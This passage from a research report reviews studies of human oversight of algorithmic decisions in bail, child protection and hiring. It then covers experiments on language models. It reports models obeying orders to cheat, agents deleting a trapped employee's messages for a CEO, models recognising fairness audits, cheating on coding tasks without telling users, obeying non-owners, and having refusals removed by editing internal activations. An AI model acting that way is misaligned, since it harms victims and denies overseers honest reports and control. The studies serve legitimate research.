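People who judged for themselves first did no better than people who started from the score. But participants had chosen their own strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen varied how people received the score, and one version had them make a prediction before seeing it. Some versions made participants' predictions more accurate, but in every version they still judged the score's accuracy poorly and showed bias in how they used it.

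Having reviewers decide before they see the system's output might improve their independence more than their accuracy. Recording those initial decisions would let an auditor measure how much the system changed each one, which is otherwise almost impossible outside a laboratory.

None of these experiments compared reviewers with little time to reviewers with plenty. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit to imitate the pressure on real recruiters, so their participants might have done better with more time. But Green and Chen's participants spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole task, less than half a minute per defendant, even though they were paid for accuracy. A caseworker with a lighter caseload might use the extra time to check the evidence, or might just finish sooner.

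An experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, suggests that people rely less on biased advice once they notice the bias. But bias against a group is hard to see in a single file. Participants in the résumé experiment saw each level of bias only once, and someone who reviews one claim at a time may never see the pattern.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend regular monitoring of the decisions that people and software make together, including a review of overrides. Monitoring final decisions could detect both bias that reviewers had copied from the software and bias they had added. Whoever analyses the records would then have the main job of finding bias, and would need enough authority to get the system or the reviewers' instructions changed. The professionals in the experiment also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice and some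 way of finding out whether their decisions had been right.

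## Field studies of officials and firms using the systems

Field studies follow judges, social workers and recruiters as they use real systems on real cases, where far more is at stake than in an experiment.

Researchers mostly use one of three designs. The simplest compares decisions before and after a system is introduced. It can cover a whole state, and a comparison group helps separate the system's effect from other changes at the same time. If releases rise by 18 percentage points among defendants covered by a new rule and by 3 points among the rest, the rule probably accounts for about 15 of the 18 points.

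Researchers can also compare officials who use the same system but override it in different ways. This works when cases reach the officials more or less at random, as they did in New York's courts. The comparison can show whose overrides help, but not what would have happened without the system.

Randomized trials are the clearest way to measure a system's effect. A computer randomly picks the cases in which the official sees the system's output, so those cases should otherwise be similar to the rest. But these trials tend to cover a single court or agency. Officials may also apply habits they learned from the system to cases where they don't see its output, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

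### Kentucky's judges before and after a new law

In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer interviewed each defendant after arrest and added up a risk score from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a branch of the US central bank, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes.

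That June, a new law required judges to consider the risk level in every case and recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could still require bail money if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

The law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

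The law had less effect on how many people stayed in jail. An opinion piece in The Hill describes a small fall in Kentucky's detention rate, which also faded. It says risk scores contributed to a dramatic fall in detention in New Jersey, but detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the court adopted a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, argue that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the scores.

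Kentucky stopped using this version of the score in mid-2013, so the 2016 figures also reflect a different tool, and stubborn judges may not be the only cause of the fading.

### How a recommendation can shift the blame

A risk score and a recommendation usually come together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. In Kentucky, however, judges could already ask for the risk level before the law added the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this to separate the two effects. If a recommendation only conveys information about risk, adding one should not have changed judges' decisions.

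The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. High-risk defendants are the comparison group, because the law made no recommendation for them. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

Part of the rise might have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before the law required them to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases, and adjusts for the cases in which they had not. For defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent from the earlier rate of 16 percent.

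Albright also looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see they were low-risk, so the recommendation added no new information. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for judges. In a simple model, the judge compares two costs to herself:

- money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to her of jailing him
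- no money bail: the chance that he misses court or commits a new offence × the cost to her of a visible mistake

Suppose a defendant has a 0.5 probability of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and she counts his detention as a loss of 1. If she releases him without money bail, he has a 0.2 probability of getting into trouble, and she counts the resulting public criticism as a loss of 4. Her expected loss is 0.5 with money bail and 0.8 without it, so she sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release without money bail, and she can tell her critics that she followed its advice. If that halves her loss from criticism, her expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.4 and she releases him, though neither his risk nor her estimate of it has changed.

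The evidence that blame was the reason is indirect. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. But nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected. They may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright makes the broader claim that recommendations change the burden of making certain decisions. The data support that claim better than they support any single explanation of where the burden comes from.

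*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Public scrutiny was one of the pressures on them.

The cut-off in Kentucky was a political choice. About 90 percent of defendants scored below 14, so the law recommended leniency for nearly everyone, while judges were lenient in 32 percent of cases. A cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' existing practice. Legislators openly took over some of the judges' discretion by statute. But the judges kept much of it, since they still demanded money bail from more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended leniency.

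Albright cites David Hausman's study of the US immigration agency, which found that the agency's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so the loss of the recommendations may explain only part of the fall.

These results weaken the common defence that automated advice is only one of many pieces of information behind a decision. The company that built the health algorithm said this about doctors' use of its recommendation when Obermeyer and colleagues reported the algorithm's racial bias. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they had plenty of other information.

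It may not have changed them equally for everyone. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, reports that after the law took effect, moderate-risk Black defendants were less likely to get pretrial release than moderate-risk white defendants, a gap that had not been visible before. The recommendation was the same for both groups, but judges overrode it more often for Black defendants. Slides from an earlier stage of Albright's project show the same pattern, but it is not in the main text of the 2025 paper.

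Albright's study has less than three months of data from before the law, a short baseline. It also measures judges' decisions but not what defendants did next, so it can't show whether the additional leniency was wise.

### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

To evaluate judges' overrides of an algorithm, researchers have to separate skill from strictness. A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends will see fewer missed court dates, even if she picks the extra people at random. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city with the algorithm at the same release rate.

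A judge might release 70 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom then miss court or are arrested again. If the 70 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have included only 11 such people, her overrides made the outcome worse. If they would have included 17, she used information the algorithm lacked.

Ninety percent of the judges resembled the first example, and most did no better with their overrides than if they had picked the cases at random.

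One reason may be that judges react to events unrelated to the defendant. Albright notes that the same researchers found judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Such an arrest may remind judges that newspapers criticize their colleagues when a defendant they released goes on to commit a crime.

The other 10 percent of judges at least matched the algorithm. A court could in principle let only these judges override it, but would need years of records to identify them. That policy would also treat accuracy as the only purpose of an override. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the evidence against him is weak will look like a poor forecaster in this kind of study.

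Overrides can also protect a group from the system. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had fully followed a sentencing algorithm's recommendations. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been a higher relative rate of imprisonment for defendants under 23, so the judges' departures from the algorithm had mostly benefited young defendants.

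### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions? (2024)*, Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment, the ready-made tool that made more errors on its own than judges did.

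Random assignment removes much of the difficulty caused by selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, N, would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 700 of these N people when she sees the score and to 680 when she doesn't. She therefore imposes needless cash bail on N − 700 people with the score and N − 680 without it. Whatever N is, 20 fewer people get needless cash bail with the score, so the researchers don't have to guess how any particular defendant given cash bail would have behaved.

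Based on preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making (2020)* reports that the risk score had little overall impact on the judge's decisions, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. There were signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The score had no substantial effect on racial differences.

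The same analysis suggests that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. A judge who gave severe recommendations little weight may therefore have been right, so the small effect isn't necessarily the judge's failure. The trial covered only one judge, who may not be typical.

Researchers have since tested the same tool in a separate randomised trial in Utah. According to *Triage Score (2026)*, they also have all the information available to judges at the time of each decision, so they can compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone.

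### Child protection teams in Colorado

A trial in a large Colorado county provides some of the best evidence for combining software with human judgement. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills gave these teams risk scores for randomly chosen families. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

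The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services, and did not use race or the new allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud, looked at the score if it was available, and talked until everyone agreed. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

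Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the software had produced. Injury-related admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that chance would match or exceed about 5 times in 100 if the score had no effect. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, though other combinations gave similar results.

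The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by investigating more families or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 6 percent of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11 percent when it did. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had scores later had fewer worrying hospital visits.

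The best explanation is that the score summarised a long family history, which left the team free to think about what was new. Teams with the score wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings, and how the present report differed from past ones. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding workers to consider the family's history.

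The results on race are encouraging but uncertain. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, while the rates were comparable with it. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The score also appeared to shrink the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others by 50 to 80 percent, but these reductions are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills have withdrawn because it came from a software error.

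They also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate comes from a simulation, because a trial without human decision-makers was legally and practically impossible. A child with no history would get a low score even after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The study belongs to a research programme whose leaders include the tool's main developer, so replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

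The families had no part in these decisions. If a team decides against an investigation, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Hospital records can show that the teams chose well, but not whether a parent could have challenged an error in the history used to calculate the score.

### Job interviews by an AI recruiter

In the largest hiring trial, AI conducted some of the interviews and people made the hiring decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents (2026)*, a review of AI in recruitment, reports that 67,056 were eligible for random assignment. The main comparison uses the 53,660 applicants whom the company assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The other eligible applicants could choose,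 and 78 percent of them chose the AI.

The AI spoke with applicants, followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters, and asked its own follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and standardised test, and decided whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 9.73 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by a human, an increase of 12 percent. The share who started work was 18 percent higher with the AI, and the share still employed a month later was 17 percent higher. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than human interviewers.

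The additional hires don't seem to have been weaker. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to stay a month. According to the 2026 version, hired workers' productivity also did not decline.

Jabarian and Henkel think the main reason is consistency. Interviews by different recruiters vary in ways that have nothing to do with the applicants, which adds noise to the evidence the company uses to decide. The AI interviewed more uniformly but still responded to what each applicant said. The software reduced noise while people kept the final decision.

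Some of the improvement might come from a fresh and slower review of the applicant rather than from the AI's interviewing. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas a recruiter who hadn't taken part judged the AI's interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. A company could also get this kind of review by having a second recruiter read the transcript.

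In a survey, 5.98 percent of applicants interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30 percent of those interviewed by AI. The difference is statistically significant and matters in its own right, because people who feel insulted in an interview are harmed even if they get the job. But the survey measured what applicants perceived. Testing whether hiring became less biased would require comparing the offers that equally able men and women received. In another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's.

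About 7 percent of the AI interviews had technical difficulties, and 5 percent of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. The company had no role in the analysis, although Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### Why the results differ

Scores alone have usually changed little in the courts. *Man and machine* concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky is the main exception, at least in the early years, but its judges also received a recommendation from the legislature with the score.

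Software seems to help most when the person who can override it has relevant information that the software lacks. The Colorado teams had just heard the new allegation, and knew that the score didn't account for it. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information that their algorithm lacked, but gained nothing from it. The judges decided alone, while the Colorado social workers had to persuade their colleagues, which may have filtered out some bad reasons for ignoring a score. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams.

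Fear of blame can lead officials to act against their own judgment. A judge who is sure that a defendant is harmless may still require cash bail if she alone will answer for a mistake. The right to override then has little practical effect unless someone with more authority shares the responsibility. This explanation is plausible but untested, since it rests on comparing a few studies of different jobs, tools and outcomes.

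The studies also measured different things, and a good result on one can't stand in for another.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Whether judges demanded money bail | Influence on decisions, with blame as a possible cause |
| Angelova and colleagues | Defendants' misconduct at equal release rates | Accuracy of overrides |
| Imai and colleagues | One judge's decisions, by risk, sex and race | Influence on decisions, and bias |
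| Grimon and Mills | Hospital visits, and investigations by race | Accuracy, and bias |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Offers, job starts, retention and a survey | Quality of hiring, and perceived bias |

None of these outcomes directly measures accountability in Bovens's sense. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the people affected by the decisions and record how many asked for an explanation, how many got one, and how often someone changed the decision as a result. Kentucky's law could have supplied part of this information, because it required judges to give a reason whenever they overrode the recommendation. But the state's court data don't show what judges and officers discussed on the phone.

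## Experiments on language models that decide or carry out orders

Kentucky's judges got a score based on a short list of yes-or-no questions. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can read almost any text, so a firm can give it a job advert and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Bias can enter when a developer trains the model on an enormous amount of writing, when the developer trains it further to give answers that people prefer (a step known as alignment), or when the firm adds a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary words.

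Language-model agents could also replace officials who carry out orders, so it matters whether an agent would refuse an order that a person would refuse.

### Two applications that differ only in the name

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 percent more often than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later tested 108 of the country's largest companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

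These paired tests suit language models well because the models read the name along with the rest of the résumé, and researchers can give a model thousands of résumés at little cost.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched made-up applicants to about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants. The gap depends only on the pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443:

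gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps may be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for a gender gap favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

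Gao and colleagues think that changes in alignment training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their study included only one model from 2023. An employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have replaced a bias towards white-sounding names with a smaller one towards Black-sounding names. A later move to GPT-5.4-mini would have left no measurable gap by race or sex, and nobody at the firm would have decided on any of these changes in bias.

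### Realistic prompts

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most of a model's bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions stopped working once the prompt looked more like one a real employer would write. They showed models the same résumés under different names, and every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. The table shows the results for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

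| What the prompt contained, besides the anti-bias instruction | Gap in interview rates in favour of Black applicants |
|---|---|
| Little else | Near zero |
| A description of Meta's company culture | 6 to 9 points |
| The same description, and a request to reason before answering | None measurable |
| The same again, and an order to accept only the top 10 percent | The gap returned |

Across all the models and prompts, the gaps reached 12 percentage points. They always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which had been an obvious possible cause.

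In these tests, a firm that strengthened its anti-bias instruction might have changed very little, while a sentence about being selective, though unrelated to race, could bring the gap back. The developer's training and the employer's prompt produced the bias together, and neither party could easily have predicted it from its own part.

In one setting, a version of Anthropic's Claude changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

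Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models themselves. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the researchers looked for the direction in those numbers that separates text about Black people from text about white people. Let v be the model's numbers at some point, u the direction (with a length of 1), v·u the distance that v extends along it, and b the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit is:

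new v = v − (v·u − b)u

If Black applicants average 4 along this direction and white applicants average 2, then b is 3. The edit sets every applicant's value along the direction to 3 and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for sex. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, while the models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

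The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could test it only on models whose developers had published them. An employer that rents a model over the internet normally has to rely on the developer to make the edit. The experiment was also simpler than real hiring, since most prompts lacked a detailed job description. Marks works for Anthropic, which made some of the models tested.

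### Newer models that recognise the test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and hospital triage. The models rated applications one at a time, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the size of the largest racial effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

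Vohra and Ravikiran's result is encouraging about the newer models, but it doesn't overturn the findings on realistic prompts, because their prompts were short, didn't describe a company and didn't tell the model to be selective. The newer models may be fairer, or the prompts may have been too simple to bring out the models' biases.

The models also usually recognised the standard version of the test, in which the researchers showed them one application under four names. When later asked what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks don't prove that they were hiding a preference. When the applications varied in quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, so the researchers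 relied on that version for their findings on ranking. A regulator who used the standard version would learn very little about how a model ranks real applicants.

Results can also depend on how researchers signal race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. A model that treats people fairly when their names signal race might still treat them unfairly when the cue is a dialect or membership of a Black students' association.

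None of these audits tested a complete product in use. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all of the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The audits can't settle those claims because they didn't test Workday's software. But the ruling means that a supplier may have to explain its system to a court, the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

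### The argument that obedient software removes a check

Software that reduces bias by replacing officials might also end their refusals of unlawful orders. In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda that the Institute for Law & AI also published, a group of legal scholars warn of this danger in the American government. Their argument has four steps:

1. A leader who wants to abuse power on a large scale needs many people to carry out the orders.
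2. Some of those people will refuse, or will tell outsiders.
3. Software will do neither by default.
4. A government that replaces those people with software therefore loses a check on abuse.

Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", including those of soldiers and officials. It says it wants Claude's refusals to serve as a similar check.

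For the second step, the legal scholars give reasons why an American official might resist. The law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break it. They may also fear prosecution under a later president, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The scholars also list abuses that became public because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

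A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose n officials know about an abuse, and each has an independent probability p of leaking it. Then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.05 and 50 officials know, the chance is about 92 percent. If software does most of the work and only five officials know, the chance falls to about 23 percent. Real officials influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But they show that a government could lose most of this check without replacing everyone.

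In the third step, the scholars predict that developers will optimise government systems for obedience and build them to keep secrets. They add that software could act too quickly for a court to stop it, which would also weaken a check outside the agency.

### An experiment on orders to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to dishonest orders. The first experiments tested the people who give the orders. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

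| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Participants who cheated by writing rules had to type something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", while those who cheated with the dial only had to say that they cared about profit. An official who tells an agent to recover as much money as possible is in a similar position. He also leaves less evidence, because an auditor can compare a written rule with the law, while a goal such as saving money is legal.

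Next, 390 participants each wrote two sets of instructions in ordinary words, one for a person and one for a language model. In the die-roll task, they asked for about as much cheating from the model as from the person. Then 975 other people and GPT-4 carried out the instructions. The people could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer had intended, so they lost money if they refused a request to cheat.

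The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a "tax". An order to cheat fully meant declaring no income. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, one of the institutions involved, reports how often people and the model complied with such orders.

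| Task | People who fully complied | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The model was therefore more than twice as obedient in both tasks. But in the tax task, people were no more likely than the model to be completely honest. When ordered to declare nothing, both declared the full income 35 percent of the time. People declared part of the income in another 39 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the model, so their additional resistance consisted of softening the order. An official can do the same by chasing a doubtful debt slowly or for a smaller sum, and her superiors may never notice.

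Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 refuse orders to cheat. With no warning, Llama obeyed 79 percent of the orders to cheat fully on the die rolls, and each of the others obeyed 98 percent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases. The only warning that made all four mostly honest was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and it did so only when placed at the end of the user's own message, not in the background instructions that a firm would normally control.

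In practice, this remedy would depend on the person giving the order, and someone who orders an agent to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. A firm's software could add the sentence automatically, but the firm would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

### Refusal in newer models

Those four models date from 2023 and 2024. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models, some of them newer, with a more serious order. Each model played an agent that monitors staff messages at a fictional trading firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then messages a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with a reckless employee permanently, and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

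Over ten runs per model, the agents deleted the messages in 105 of 160 cases. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large, deleted them every time, and four never did. GPT-5.2 refused and also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so models from the same company can behave in opposite ways.

Rivasseau tested one scenario without a human comparison group, and some models may have realised that the story was a test. Even so, the results show that language models don't inevitably obey. They also suggest that refusal depends on the offence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed nearly every order to cheat on die rolls but refused all ten orders to hide a violent crime. Unlawful orders in a benefits agency, such as orders to send letters demanding money that nobody owes, would probably look more like the die rolls, because each one is small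 and resembles ordinary paperwork. A model that refuses to cover up a murder might therefore still send thousands of these letters.

Other recent experiments measured related behaviour:

- *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that agents' compliance with a rule collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. A check on managers is of little use if a manager can switch it off by saying so.
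- In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams and had a chance to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever their teammates did. An agency's choice of supplier could therefore matter more than any instruction it writes.
- *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. What the models had said about taking shortcuts was only weakly related to whether they cheated, although the study covered few models. When they did cheat, they clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27 percent of cases.

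In 2026 tests, agents also acted outside their authorised scope, which is a new risk rather than a relocated one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners.

### Whether human resistance is worth preserving

People often obey too. Four in ten participants carried out an order to be fully dishonest about die rolls for a few cents, and an official who depends on a salary has far more to lose by refusing. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. Even open objections can fail, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts.

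This objection weakens the case for relying on refusals, since a ministry can often give the work to someone more willing. It weakens the case for relying on leaks less, because one leak can be enough. Officials' inconsistency is a fault when they decide claims, but it is useful here because among 50 officials who differ in courage and conscience, one may well speak up. Copies of one model will tend to respond alike, just as shared hiring software can reject the same applicant everywhere.

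Resistance can also be wrong. An unelected official might obstruct a programme that voters elected the government to carry out, for example by refusing to apply a generous new benefit rule because she thinks claimants are lazy. The Lawfare agenda accepts that obedient software could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is desirable. The aim should therefore be to preserve resistance to unlawful orders, not resistance in general.

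AI agents might be better than people at refusing unlawful orders and carrying out lawful ones, if developers could build them to follow the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes legal alignment, a field that aims to design AI systems that comply with legal rules and respect legal principles. Such an agent would refuse an unlawful order without the risk of losing a job, and would carry out a lawful order even if it had been trained to consider it unwise. The Lawfare agenda includes the question of whether government AI agents could also obey court orders automatically and report abuses to Congress, which would be a stronger check than most offices have now.

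An agent that refuses unlawful orders still needs someone to tell it what the law is. If it had faithfully followed the incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system, it would have refused cancer patients their health insurance. Disputed cases are harder still. The US Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do, and the legal scholars worry that its opinions increasingly protect doubtful actions. If an agent treated those opinions as the law, a president could overcome the agent's refusal by obtaining a favourable opinion.

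Following rules strictly can also hurt the people a check is meant to protect. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around the benefits system's mistakes. An agent in their place might well have refused, leaving claimants without benefits.

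### Who would control the refusals

When officials can refuse orders, that power is spread among thousands of people. If AI agents replace them, it moves to whoever can change the agents' behaviour. The developer can do this through training, and the agency can do it by changing the prompt or switching suppliers. Anthropic's constitution leaves this power mainly with Anthropic, an unelected private company.

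A government can put pressure on a developer far more easily than on thousands of officials. The Lawfare agenda's reasons for concern include government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. If a company gives in, its next update can change every copy of its model.

An agency may not need to apply pressure, because it can buy a more obedient model. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In Rivasseau's scenario, an official who wanted the messages deleted could have picked any of seven models that always obeyed.

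Anyone with access to a model's internal numbers may also be able to remove its refusals directly. Karvonen and Marks note that other researchers have already done this with a technique closely related to the one that reduced racial bias. A government that runs its own copy of a model could therefore use much the same method to make it treat job applicants more fairly and to make it carry out ministers' orders that it would otherwise refuse.

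Legislators could take some of this control. The Lawfare agenda asks whether Congress should have to approve individual systems for particular government functions. Congress could then require a system to refuse certain orders and have independent testers check that it does. But the testers would need to examine the copy the agency uses, with the agency's prompts, and repeat the tests whenever either changed.

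## Official inquiries into systems that failed

In the experiments on dishonest orders, nobody could ask a lawyer whether an order was legal, and the people who stood to lose money could not complain to a tribunal. Governments have both, as well as auditors, ombudsmen, parliaments and courts. When an automated system does serious harm, an official inquiry can often establish what each of these did about it.

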